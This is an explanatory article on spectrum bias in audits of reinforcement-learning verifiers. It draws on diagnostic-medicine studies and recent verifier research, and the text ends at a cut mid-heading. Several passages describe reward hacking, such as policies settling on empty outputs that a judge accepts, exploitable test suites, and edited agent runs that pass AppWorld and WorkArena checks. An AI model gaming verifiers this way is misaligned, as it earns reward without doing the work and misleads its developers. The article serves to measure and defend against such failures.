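# Spectrum bias in verifier audits enriched with hard and adversarial cases

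## What spectrum bias is and how it applies to verifier audits

Spectrum bias is the error of assuming a test will be as accurate on one mix of cases as it was on another. The term comes from diagnostic medicine. A blood test may separate hospital patients from healthy volunteers almost perfectly, then do much worse in an ordinary clinic, where more people are only slightly ill or have a similar illness. The same error can occur with any classifier checked on a sample that differs from the material it normally handles, including verifiers, the automatic graders used in reinforcement learning.

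In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) produces many outputs (rollouts). A verifier sets the reward for each rollout by accepting or rejecting it, and training makes the highly rewarded kinds of output more likely. Some verifiers compare a final answer with a stored one, some run submitted code against a test suite, and some are language models acting as judges. All of them make mistakes, and the policy learns from mistaken rewards just as it does from correct ones. Developers therefore audit their verifiers by taking a sample of rollouts, obtaining a gold label for each (a trusted judgement of correct or wrong, often from a human expert), and counting where the verdicts agree and disagree with the labels.

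| | Gold label: correct | Gold label: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepts** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **Verifier rejects** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The usual error rates differ in what they divide by:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is TP / (TP + FN), the share of gold-correct rollouts that the verifier accepts. Medicine calls it sensitivity and machine learning often calls it recall.
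- The false positive rate (FPR) is FP / (FP + TN), the share of gold-wrong rollouts that the verifier accepts. Medical papers usually give its complement, specificity, which is 1 − FPR.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of accepted rollouts that are gold-correct. The medical name is positive predictive value.

Suppose an audit covers 1,000 rollouts, 400 of them correct and 600 wrong, and the verifier accepts 380 of the correct ones and 30 of the wrong ones. Then TPR is 95% (380/400), FPR is 5% (30/600), and precision is about 93% (380/410). People often confuse these denominators. Catalog of Bias' reference entry *Spectrum bias* defines sensitivity (TPR) as "the proportion of people testing positive who actually have the disease", which is precision, and a reader's comment under the entry points out the error.

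Precision also depends on something that has nothing to do with the verifier, namely the share π of rollouts that are correct:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

An auditor who chooses how many correct and how many wrong rollouts to include sets π, and the measured precision depends on that choice. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) describes a medical study with this problem. Its investigators compared 63 emergency patients who had a spinal abscess with 126 who had spine pain but no abscess. Five of the abscess patients and one of the others showed the "classic triad" of symptoms, so the investigators reported a positive predictive value of 5/6, or 83%. That figure holds only where a third of such patients have an abscess, and the study had that proportion only because the investigators picked two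 controls for every case.

TPR and FPR avoid this problem because each uses a single column of the table. If the auditor doubles the number of wrong rollouts by drawing more at random from the same source, the expected FPR stays the same. Many people therefore treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of a test that can be measured once and applied elsewhere. Spectrum bias is the error that results when that assumption fails.

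### Origin of the concept and the two terms

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why many diagnostic tests had proved valueless after doctors adopted them with optimism. They reviewed a series of investigations and found two recurring faults. Some investigators had not kept their reading of the test independent of the true diagnosis. Others had studied too narrow a range of patients, with or without the disease, which could falsely raise both sensitivity and specificity. The two researchers thought that avoiding these faults might have prevented the early enthusiasm and later disillusionment over the carcinoembryonic antigen test (a blood marker for cancer) and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test (which doctors had hoped would detect bacterial infection).

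The phrase "spectrum bias" grew out of that paper but does not appear in it. Mulherin and Miller (2002), in *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?*, proposed "spectrum effect" instead. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, agree, arguing that performance inherently varies between subgroups of a population. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, make the related argument that an estimate from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group.

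The terms "spectrum effect" and "spectrum bias" are both worth keeping because they describe different things. The spectrum effect is that a verifier errs more often on some kinds of rollout than on others, and no audit design can change that. Spectrum bias is the mistake of measuring a rate on one mix of rollouts and quoting it for another.

### Why the rates depend on the mix of cases

Usher-Smith and colleagues explain the mechanism with conditions such as diabetes, where the disease is one end of a continuous scale. Doctors diagnose diabetes when fasting glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L, but the test only estimates a person's true value. If the estimate is off by 0.5 mmol/L, a person whose true value is 12 will still be classified correctly, while a person at 7.2 may easily be misclassified. The chance of misclassification is therefore high near the cut-off and falls with distance from it in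 either direction.

Sensitivity is an average of these individual chances over all the diseased people in the sample, and specificity is the same kind of average over the healthy ones. Divide the gold-correct rollouts of an audit into kinds, easy and hard for example, and the dependence is plain:

TPR = s₁ × TPR₁ + s₂ × TPR₂ + …

Here s₁ is the share of gold-correct rollouts that belong to kind 1, TPR₁ is the verifier's true positive rate on that kind, and so on. FPR can be split up in the same way over the gold-wrong rollouts. The rate within each kind depends on the verifier, provided the kinds are narrow enough, and the shares depend on how the sample was built.

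Usher-Smith and colleagues ran two simulations to see how much this matters. In the first, X followed a single bell curve, which they slid along the scale while holding the cut-off at 7. When the curve was mostly below the cut-off, only 2.3% of people had the disease, and most of them were just above the cut-off. When prevalence was near 50%, many of the people with the disease were far above it. As prevalence fell, sensitivity fell and specificity rose, each varying by about 30%. In the second simulation, X had two peaks, one for healthy people and one for people with the disease, with few people in between. At 20% prevalence, the single curve gave a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, while the two-peaked population gave 98% and 99%. Prevalence can't explain this difference because it was the same in both populations. Usher-Smith and colleagues attribute it to the smaller number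 of people close to the cut-off in the second population.

They also work out how such a gap affects a decision. In their example, a general practitioner reads two reports on a new test for bacterial infection. One compared patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from the orthopaedic clinic, and found 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The other tested a general population and found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. If 10% of the doctor's own patients have the infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection on the first report's figures and a 50% chance on the second's. A doctor who corrects for prevalence will therefore still get the wrong probability if the sensitivity and specificity come from a sample unlike the doctor's own patients.

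Some hard cases are look-alikes rather than cases near a cut-off. Kohn and colleagues give the example of B-type natriuretic peptide, a hormone that rises in heart failure. A study of emergency patients with shortness of breath included 842 who did not have acute heart failure. Of these, 72 had a chronic weakness of the heart but were breathless for some other reason, such as bronchitis, and their hormone levels averaged about three times those of the rest. Specificity was 76% with all 842 patients included and would have been about 82% without the 72. Those percentages imply that the test wrongly flagged most of the 72, who made up under a tenth of the non-cases but roughly three in ten of the false positives.

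Verifiers face hard cases among both correct and incorrect rollouts. An answer checker may reject a correct answer because its format is unusual, and a test suite will pass a program that fails only on a rare input the suite omits. The error rates an audit reports depend heavily on the share of such rollouts it includes.

### A direct measurement: antibody tests for SARS-CoV-2

Simulations show that the effect can be large under chosen assumptions. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* (Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues, 2021) measured it on real samples by evaluating the same tests with and without the borderline cases.

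The study used a random sample of residents of Tirschenreuth, a German county that the first wave of the pandemic hit hard. Of these, 4,185 people had complete results from three antibody tests. The gold standard was a neutralisation assay, which measures how well a person's serum stops a stand-in virus from infecting cells, but it was too laborious to run on everyone. The researchers selected 430 of the 432 people who had tested positive on at least one antibody test and 426 people of matching age and sex who had tested negative on all three. Positives were therefore heavily over-represented among the 856 sera. To correct for this, the researchers weighted each serum in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so that the results represented the full cohort of 4,185.

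The researchers then deliberately distorted the sample. In the neutralisation assay, serum counted as positive at a value of 20 or more. They removed all 241 sera with values between 1 and 100, weighted the remaining 615 clearly negative or clearly positive sera up to 4,185 again, and recomputed everything. They had fixed the limits in advance and ran the analysis once, so they did not search for a dramatic result. The percentages below have 95% confidence intervals.

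| Test | Sensitivity, all 856 sera | Sensitivity without the 241 borderline sera | Gain in sensitivity (points) | Change in specificity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roche Elecsys S | 97.19 (94.96–98.45) | 99.54 (97.37–99.92) | 2.35 | +0.26 |
| Roche Elecsys N | 93.86 (90.93–95.89) | 100.00 (98.20–100.00) | 6.14 | +0.24 |
| YHLO | 85.26 (81.27–88.52) | 95.87 (92.25–97.84) | 10.61 | +0.08 |
| In-house ELISA, IgG | 89.17 (85.58–91.95) | 98.17 (95.30–99.30) | 9.00 | +0.20 |
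| In-house ELISA, IgG, IgA and IgM combined | 92.24 (89.05–94.56) | 99.08 (96.64–99.75) | 6.84 | −0.05 |
| In-house ELISA, IgM only | 10.43 (7.70–13.97) | 16.51 (12.09–22.14) | 6.08 | +0.14 |
| In-house ELISA, IgA only | 24.45 (20.34–29.09) | 32.11 (26.15–38.71) | 7.66 | −0.40 |

Measured sensitivity rose for every test. For YHLO, the share of positives missed fell from about 15% to about 4%, although the test itself had not changed. The results from the trimmed sample were also close to the manufacturers' claims. YHLO's published sensitivity was 97.3%, compared with 95.9% from clear-cut sera and 85.3% in the population. Einhauser and colleagues suggest this is because developers had little positive serum in early 2020, and what they had came from symptomatic patients, some of them in hospital. Tests that reached the market earlier showed larger gains. Weighting the remaining 615 sera up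 to 4,185 people did not help, because it corrects the balance only among those sera and cannot replace the 241 that the researchers removed.

Specificity hardly changed. For most of the tests it was already around 99% and had little room to rise. The combined ELISA started lower, at 95.0%, but its specificity still fell slightly when the borderline sera were excluded, so its false positives evidently did not cluster near the cut-off of the neutralisation assay. A case that is borderline for the gold standard is therefore not necessarily hard for the test, and the same applies to verifiers. If two human experts struggle to agree on whether a proof is complete, the proof may or may not be difficult for the verifier, so an auditor has to check.

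### How large the bias is across many studies

One study of one virus cannot establish the typical size of the effect, but medical reviews that compare many evaluations of the same tests can. These reviews focus on the case-control design, in which investigators recruit people known to have the disease and, separately, people known not to have it. This design tends to produce what Kohn and colleagues call the "sickest of the sick" and the "wellest of the well", with few people in the middle.

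The reviews use the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines both error rates into one number. It is the odds that the test accepts a true case, TPR / (1 − TPR), divided by the odds that it accepts a non-case, FPR / (1 − FPR). A relative diagnostic odds ratio of 3 means that studies with some design flaw report odds ratios three times as high as studies of the same test without it. For example, if a test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a threefold inflation is split equally between them, the flawed study reports about 87% and 94%.

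Pavlou and colleagues take the threefold figure from *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999), which examined 184 studies of 218 tests. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006) repeated the analysis on 487 other studies, using a statistical model that let the effect differ between tests. Case-control studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls had a relative odds ratio of 4.9 (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 37.3), while the remaining case-control studies had one of 1.1 (0.4 to 3.4).

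The 4.9 often appears without its interval, which should be reported because it includes 1 and so leaves even the direction of the effect uncertain. The estimate rests on five studies in two meta-analyses, which disagreed. The overestimate was severe for a blood test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire on alcohol abuse. The pair of estimates suggests that recruiting cases and controls separately may do little harm in itself, and that the problem comes from leaving out the middle of the spectrum. The effect does not always appear. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a meta-analysis, excluded four studies with separate control groups and found that overall accuracy did not materially change. However, the five remaining studies gave a sensitivity anywhere from 59% to 92%, too wide a range to rule out a moderate bias.

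I would not, on this evidence, expect any standard correction factor to exist.

 The size depends on the test and on which cases are missing, so it has to come from measurement each time.

### The reversal in verifier audits

In nearly all of these medical examples, the sample held too many clear cases, which made the test look better than it was. An enriched verifier audit instead holds too many hard cases. Gold labels are expensive, and the verifier grades most rollouts in a random sample correctly, so auditors add borderline outputs, adversarial outputs, and outputs of types the verifier has misgraded before. This finds more failures per label, but it also makes the verifier look worse than it is on ordinary rollouts.

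The mix of wrong rollouts in an audit can bias the measured FPR in either direction, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 95% of the wrong rollouts in training are plainly wrong and the verifier accepts 1% of them, while the other 5% are near misses and it accepts 40% of them. Its FPR in training is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or just under 3%. An audit that included only plainly wrong rollouts would give an FPR of 1%, while an audit with equal numbers of plainly wrong rollouts and near misses would give 20.5%, about seven times the true rate.

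Medicine has some evidence of bias in this direction too. Rutjes and colleagues found lower accuracy in studies that selected patients because a doctor had referred them for the test than in studies that selected on symptoms, with a relative odds ratio of 0.5 (0.3 to 0.9). They speculate that patients whose diagnosis is obvious or very unlikely don't get the test, which leaves the uncertain cases. But the studies they classed as posing an "increased challenge" to the test showed no average difference, at 1.0 (0.6 to 1.7), so a sample labelled difficult does not always lower the measured accuracy.

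Part of a biased result can still be useful if the direction of the bias is known. Kohn and colleagues point out that if a study's flaws should make a test look better and the test still does badly, the bad result stands. Enriching an audit should instead make a verifier look worse, so a verifier that keeps a low FPR on a sample full of near misses very probably has a low FPR on ordinary rollouts too. This holds only if the added cases really are harder for that verifier than the ones they replace. A high FPR on the same sample is much less informative about training, because the verifier could be failing everywhere or only on the rare cases the auditor looked for.

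## Choosing the outputs the error rate should describe

A verifier's FPR depends on the mix of wrong rollouts, so it has no definite value until someone specifies the target population, meaning the rollouts the rate should cover.

Even an FPR of zero applies only to the population on which it was measured. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests verifiers on automatically generated cases and explains that a zero in its results means zero on those cases, not on all possible outputs.

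### The choices that define a population

An auditor has at least five things to settle, and each option answers a different question.

| Choice | Option | Question the rate then answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The training prompts, as often as training uses them | How often does the verifier err in this run? |
| | A wider pool of similar prompts | How often would it err on new prompts of this type? |
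| Checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) | The current one | How reliable are the rewards now? |
| | All checkpoints so far, pooled | How reliable have the rewards been over the whole run? |
| Sampling settings | Those of training | How reliable is the reward? |
| | Those of the final evaluation | How reliable is the reported score? |
| Verdict | All rollouts | What are the FPR and TPR? |
| | Accepted rollouts only | How much of the reward goes to wrong work? |
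| Counting | Each rollout once | What share of wrong rollouts earn a reward? |
| | Each task once | How badly does the verifier do on the average task? |

The choice of prompts alone can change a rate substantially. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran three widely used rule-based answer checkers on responses to prompts from four mathematics datasets, using gold labels from GPT-4o. On responses from one strong model, all three had a precision above 99%, but recall (TPR) dropped to 78% on the hardest dataset, Skywork-OR1. On a set of general science questions, one of the checkers had a recall of only 47%. A developer who used the mathematics figure for a science run would greatly underestimate how many correct answers go unrewarded.

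Even after the type of prompt is settled, the error rate can describe either a fixed list of prompts or the wider pool they came from. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy across all similar questions. The second has a wider margin of error because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of the larger set.

Sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how varied the outputs are, and the maximum length. Length affected the grading in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, where Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to disprove false mathematical statements. In a side test, the model had to recognise 347 true theorems as true. When the original grader found no properly marked answer, it took the last "true" or "false" in the text, so a model that ran out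 of space mid-reasoning could still get credit. The untrained model scored 86% under this rule and 27% under a strict one. After reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the scores were 69% and 65%, because the trained model usually finished its answers. The loose rule's error therefore depended on both the length limit and the checkpoint.

Auditing only accepted rollouts changes what the error rate measures. Zouak and colleagues also audited their verifiers on 177 outputs, 101 accepted and 76 rejected. The annotator, one of the researchers, judged two acceptances and two rejections to be mistaken. They call 2/101, or 2.0%, the "false-accept rate", but the denominator is accepted outputs, so this is 1 − precision, not FPR. Calculating FPR also requires the share of all outputs that the verifiers accept. If they accept half, the audit implies an FPR of about 2%. If they accept 90%,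 it implies about 15%, because the denominator then contains far fewer wrong outputs. The 177 outputs also came from four random seeds and three training configurations, so no single run produced this mix.

Some verifiers receive only a subset of the outputs. Huang and colleagues built a two-stage design in which a language model judges only the outputs that a rule-based checker has rejected, and they measured candidate models on those outputs. One 7-billion-parameter model had an average recall of 59%. The rejected outputs are the right population for evaluating a second-stage verifier, but the 59% figure would be misleading for the same model working alone, because the first stage has already removed the easy correct answers.

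The last choice in the table is whether to weight rollouts or tasks equally. Suppose all eight rollouts on task A are wrong and the verifier rejects them all, while on task B one rollout out of eight is wrong and the verifier accepts it. Counting rollouts gives an FPR of 1/9, or 11%. Averaging the two tasks' rates gives 50%. The 11% describes the rewards the policy receives, while the 50% is more useful to someone deciding how many answer keys or test suites need repair. A task with no wrong rollouts has no FPR, so it is left out of the average.

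GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training method, samples several rollouts per prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If every rollout in a group gets the same verdict, the rewards provide no learning signal. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, found that this happened in about 65% of groups of eight. An auditor could further restrict the count to mixed groups, since only they change the policy, but this would raise the measured FPR. A group of eight wrong rollouts is mixed only when the verifier accepts at least one of them. The restriction would also exclude the groups in which the verifier rejected eight correct answers. A rate over mixed groups is still useful as an extra figure with its own name.

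### How the population moves as the policy improves

Training changes the policy, so even a carefully chosen population goes out of date. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of how much this could matter. The study used 15 language models, each as both solver and verifier, on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 verbal reasoning problems. Each model produced 64 responses per problem. The verifiers were reference-free, meaning they saw the problem and the response but no stored answer, and they reasoned in writing before giving a verdict.

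To compare solvers fairly, Zhou and colleagues kept only the problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong response, drew one wrong response per problem from each model, and averaged the results over eight such draws. With Qwen2.5-72B verifying mathematics, the FPR was 32% on wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% on wrong solutions by Qwen3-32B (true negative rates of 0.68 and 0.17). The trend was similar in all three domains and for nearly all the verifiers. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the kind of mistake each model makes. Weaker models make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, getting the arithmetic wrong or never finishing, while stronger ones tend to make an early error and then reason consistently from it. An automatic check of 98,782 wrong responses found fewer surface errors in the stronger models' work.

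Difficulty mostly affected false negatives. Zhou and colleagues defined a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of the 15 models and split the problems into quartiles. As the verifier, GPT-4o rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quartile and 0.6% in the easiest. The verifiers often worked out their own answer and compared it with the response, and on hard problems their own answer was often wrong. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports the 0.68-to-0.17 fall and these percentages as if they came from the same verifier, but they come from two different ones.

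None of these results come from reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not successive checkpoints of one policy, and the two models at the ends of the 0.68-to-0.17 range differ in family as well as strength. The verifier belongs to the same family as the stronger solver, which might account for some of the fall. Most answer checkers used in training also have a stored answer to compare with, so a plausible argument can't mislead them. They show a different drift. Huang and colleagues found that a rule-based checker had lower recall on stronger models' outputs, averaging 92% for two models that reason at length. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the drift remains a hypothesis for verifiers with a stored answer, and that no study has directly measured how far audits of fixed outputs understate exploitable false positives in training.

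A verifier's overall error rate can also change when its error rate on each kind of rollout stays the same. For example, GPT-4o's figures give a TPR of 99.4% on the easiest quartile and 51.0% on the hardest. If 95% of a policy's correct rollouts early in training come from the easiest quartile and the rest from the hardest, the overall TPR is 97%. If the policy then learns to solve more hard problems and the split becomes 70 to 30, the TPR falls to 85%. Because the policy has improved, the verifier now withholds reward from 15% of its correct rollouts instead of 3%.

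### When to draw a fresh sample

This arithmetic gives a rule for when an old audit has expired. Let D be the share of rollouts that would have to switch kind to turn the old mix into the new one. If the rates within each kind have stayed the same, the overall rate can have moved by at most

D × (highest rate of any kind − lowest rate of any kind).

In the example, D is 25% and the two TPRs differ by 48.4 points, so the limit is 12.1 points, which equals the actual change. A developer who can tolerate an error of two points should redraw the sample once about 4% of the correct rollouts have changed kind.

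To apply this limit, a developer can track the mix of correct rollouts without buying gold labels, by logging the length, answer format and task difficulty of accepted rollouts instead. Accepted rollouts under-represent the kinds of correct rollout that the verifier wrongly rejects, so a redraw should come somewhat earlier than the formula suggests.

No such log would have detected the rise in FPR from 32% to 83%, because the problems stayed the same while the errors became harder to see. Only new labels can reveal that kind of change, so some audits have to be scheduled in advance. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Two audits may be too few, since the survey also describes runs in which, within about 170 training steps, a policy settled on empty outputs that a model judge accepted. A reasonable schedule has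 audits at the start, at the end and at a few fixed points between, plus another whenever the mix passes the limit, the acceptance rate jumps, a new output format spreads, or someone changes the prompts, the sampling settings or the verifier. This schedule doesn't assume that false positives multiply during training, which is a separate question.

### Drawing the sample and choosing its size

For a population of training rollouts at one checkpoint, the procedure is short.

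1. Write down the population: the prompts and how often each occurs, the checkpoint, the temperature and length limit, and the verifier's version and answer-extraction settings.
2. Take the rollouts from the training log if it is complete. Otherwise generate new ones from the checkpoint with the same settings. Keep empty, truncated and unreadable outputs, because the verifier grades those too.
3. Draw prompts at random, in proportion to how often training uses them, and then draw one rollout at random from each.
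4. Record the sampling probability of every rollout drawn.
5. Label all of them. Replacing an awkward rollout with a more convenient one moves the sample towards easy cases.

If some rollouts are missing, the auditor should at least count them. Xin discarded any group with fewer than eight completions but kept a tally.

The number of labels depends on the margin of error that the auditor wants. For an expected rate p and a margin of m either side, at 95% confidence, the usual approximation is

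n = p × (1 − p) × (1.96 / m)².

Measuring an FPR of about 5% to within two points requires 457 gold-wrong rollouts. The auditor can't pick those out in advance, because labeling is how the auditor learns which rollouts are wrong. If 60% of rollouts are wrong, finding 457 takes about 760 labels. Once the policy has improved and only 10% are wrong, it takes nearly 4,600. As training succeeds, measuring FPR therefore requires more labels, while measuring TPR requires fewer.

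### Several rollouts from one prompt

The formula assumes that each label adds independent information. This assumption is easy to break when labelling rollouts from training logs, which store them in groups that share a prompt. Labelling a whole group is convenient because the annotator only has to understand the task once.

Xin used the intraclass correlation, ρ, to measure how strongly verifier errors cluster within groups of completions. This correlation is near 0 when errors fall across groups as if at random, and 1 when each group contains either only errors or none. Xin estimated ρ at 0.530 (95% confidence interval 0.500 to 0.560) from 24,998 groups of eight completions that a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, produced on prompts from three mathematics datasets.

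Survey statisticians convert such a correlation into a design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. For k rollouts per prompt it is

design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ.

With eight rollouts and ρ = 0.53 the design effect is 4.7. An audit of 800 rollouts from 100 prompts then carries about as much information as 170 independent rollouts. For a rate of 5%, an auditor who ignored the clustering would report a margin of 1.5 points either side when the real margin is 3.3. The same 800 labels go much further when they cover more prompts:

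| Prompts | Rollouts per prompt | Design effect | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | 1.00 | 800 |
| 400 | 2 | 1.53 | 523 |
| 200 | 4 | 2.59 | 309 |
| 100 | 8 | 4.71 | 170 |

Labelling more rollouts per prompt soon adds little. At a within-prompt correlation of 0.53, no number of rollouts from one prompt gives more information than 1/0.53, or about 1.9, independent labels.

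The figure of 0.53 is good enough for planning, but an auditor should replace it with an estimate from the audit's own labels. Xin took errors from the verdicts of rule-based checkers against stored answers, without human labels, and the correlation varied widely with the form of the answer. It was about zero for answers with units written in text, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. A partial run with a larger model gave 0.66 overall. FPR depends only on the gold-wrong rollouts, so k and ρ should refer to those.

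Xin also points out that some of the correlation may come from differences in prompt difficulty, and does not try to separate this from the effect of shared answer formats. If an audit draws its prompts at random, the cause does not affect the margin of error, because errors that cluster by prompt make the estimate less certain either way. The cause does matter when the target is a fixed list of prompts and the audit samples every one of them. Differences between prompts are then part of the quantity being measured and add no sampling error. NIST's narrower intervals cover this case.

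Labelling complete groups still makes sense if the question is about groups, such as how often an error changes which rollouts score above their group's average. The auditor should then calculate the interval by resampling whole prompts, as Xin did, rather than individual rollouts.

### Rare failures and the meaning of zero

A representative sample measures common errors well but often misses rare ones. If a class of failure makes up a share p of outputs, the chance that n independent random draws all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a class that makes up 0.1% of outputs, 600 draws miss it with probability 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55%. It takes about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, and about 15,000 to estimate the class's share to within 50% of its true value.

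Training involves far more outputs than any audit does. The main runs by Zouak and colleagues used 3,506 prompts, with four passes through them and four rollouts per prompt on each pass, or about 56,000 rollouts in all. If a verifier wrongly accepted a class of outputs that made up 0.1% of these, it would reward the failure about 56 times, but an audit of 600 rollouts would more likely than not contain no example of it.

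Clustering also makes rare failures easier to miss. Suppose a failure comes from broken test suites on 0.1% of tasks, affecting every rollout on those tasks and none elsewhere. An audit of 600 rollouts from 75 prompts has only 75 chances to include such a task, and a 93% chance of missing them all.

When an audit finds no failures, the same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n for n independent draws, a result known as the rule of three. For an audit that finds no failures in 600 outputs, the limit is about 0.5%.

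For FPR, n is the number of gold-wrong rollouts, not the number of labels. If 360 of the 600 rollouts were wrong and the verifier rejected them all, the limit on FPR is 3/360, or 0.8%. Zouak and colleagues report no evidence in their audit of reward hacking through verifier acceptance, where the policy earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the verifier. If the 101 accepted outputs are treated as independent random draws, that result is compatible with hacking in up to 3% of accepted outputs. They acknowledge that 177 decisions bound the error rate only coarsely. A deliberate search can find rare failures with far fewer labels, but the 3/n limit holds only for random draws, so it does not apply to the results of such a search.

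## Adding hard and adversarial cases and labelling the mixed set

An enriched sample contains outputs that the auditor suspects the verifier will misgrade. The aim is a high discovery yield, the number of distinct verifier failures found per gold label. Random sampling has a low yield when failures are rare, but if a filter happens to select the right outputs, a handful of labels may be enough to find a failure.

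The table lists seven sources of enriched cases, starting with those closest to what the policy produces in ordinary training. How the auditor can use a case later depends on the last column. A case can contribute to an estimate of the representative rate only if its sampling probability is known; otherwise, it is only evidence that a failure exists.

| Source | What it selects on | What it mainly finds | Can the auditor record a sampling probability? |
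|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | A low pass rate for the policy | Correct answers that the verifier rejects | Yes |
| Near-threshold outputs | A verifier score close to the cut-off | Narrow errors in both directions | Yes |
| Verifier disagreement | Different verdicts from two or more verifiers | Errors that the verifiers do not share | Yes |
| Known exploit patterns | A feature seen in earlier false positives | New instances of a known failure | Yes, if the filter covers the whole log |
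| Replayed exploits | Having fooled an earlier verifier | Failures that a repair missed or a later change brought back | Rarely |
| Mutated outputs | A deliberate edit to an existing output | Checks that the verifier lacks | No |
| Iterative search | Success against the verifier in earlier rounds | Failures that take several attempts to reach | No |

### Cases from the policy's own log

Hard prompts are the easiest cases to add, because the auditor only has to take more of the policy's own rollouts from prompts with a low pass rate. The gap that Zhou and colleagues found between hard and easy problems suggests that this will find many false negatives. It is a poor way to look for false positives, because the pass rate in a training log is the share of rollouts that the verifier accepted, so a task whose test suite accepts almost anything looks easy. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability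 in Code RL Training Environments*, used a language model to attack the test suites of software tasks and then checked how 134 published model submissions had done on the same tasks. On average, the submissions passed the tasks with exploitable suites 63.5% of the time and the others 25.7%. Most of that gap reflects how solvable the tasks were, but a filter for low pass rates would still have skipped many of the faulty suites. An auditor can avoid this by ranking tasks on human difficulty ratings, or by also sampling tasks with surprisingly high pass rates.

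Near-threshold selection needs a verifier that computes a number before it gives a verdict, such as a judge model's probability that a response is correct or the distance between a numerical answer and the stored one. The auditor takes more outputs from a narrow band around the cut-off. This misses any error with an extreme score. For instance, a wrong response that exactly matches a wrong answer key is as far from the cut-off as an accepted response can be. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that errors affect 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, so such keys are not rare.

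Running several verifiers over the same log requires no gold labels, and the outputs on which they disagree are useful ones to label. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which two configurations of one mathematics library disagreed on 49.9% of rewrites that were all equivalent to the reference answer. In another study they cover, the disputed outputs were mostly wrong, which suggests that the more lenient verifiers were accepting too much. The benchmark VerifyBench-Hard also selects cases by this kind of disagreement. But disagreement can't reveal an error that all the verifiers make, and model judges share many errors. In one of the surveyed studies, nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. The auditor should therefore also label a smaller share of the outputs on which all the verifiers agree.

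Once a failure is known, the auditor can also filter the log for other outputs that share its features, such as responses with no content or responses that announce a solution but never give one. Gupta and Joshi report that judges' average FPR on responses of this general kind was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 6.0% for GPT-o1. They supplied the responses themselves, so these figures describe how the judges treat the pattern. The auditor can learn how often a policy produces it only by filtering the log.

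The sampling probability is easy to calculate for all of these because the log is a complete list. If 2,000 of 50,000 logged outputs match a pattern and the auditor labels 100 of those matches at random, each match had a 1 in 20 chance of selection. If the auditor instead picks the most interesting matches by hand, that probability is unknown. An output may both come from a hard prompt and match an exploit pattern, so the auditor should set an order of priority in advance that puts each output in exactly one stratum.

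### Replayed and mutated cases

Past exploits usually come from another checkpoint or run, and someone kept them because they were failures, so their chance of entering the current audit is unknown. They are still good regression tests, but the auditor has to rerun them because verifiers change. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a revision of 731 software tasks in which the maintainers repaired or removed 480 and hardened the verifier that all the tasks share. An exploit stored before that revision may no longer work. If the new verifier rejects it, that failure is fixed, but the verifier's FPR on everything else is still unknown.

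Mutation starts from an existing output, often a correct one, and deliberately changes it. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, applied it to two benchmarks for software agents. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena uses a business platform in a web browser. In both, a program inspects the saved data to decide whether the agent succeeded. Abrich edited correct runs by hand and used a separate check of the saved data as the gold label. None of the 261 runs edited to leave work undone or change a requested value produced a false positive. Other edits completed the task but also made an unrequested change. AppWorld's tests passed six confirmed cases in which the agent had done the same thing twice, and WorkArena's form verifier, called once after submission, passed all 36 runs in which an extra field had been filled in.

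Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' source code, so the 36 out of 36 does not show that WorkArena has an FPR of 100%. Abrich also states that the counts do not estimate prevalence.

The AppWorld results also show that an edited output needs its own gold label. Besides the six confirmed cases, 33 runs with a repeated action passed, but Abrich left them unconfirmed because the repeat had not increased the count of saved changes. In WorkArena, leaving out a field was harmless in nine runs because the field's default value was already correct.

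### How the generator sets the rate

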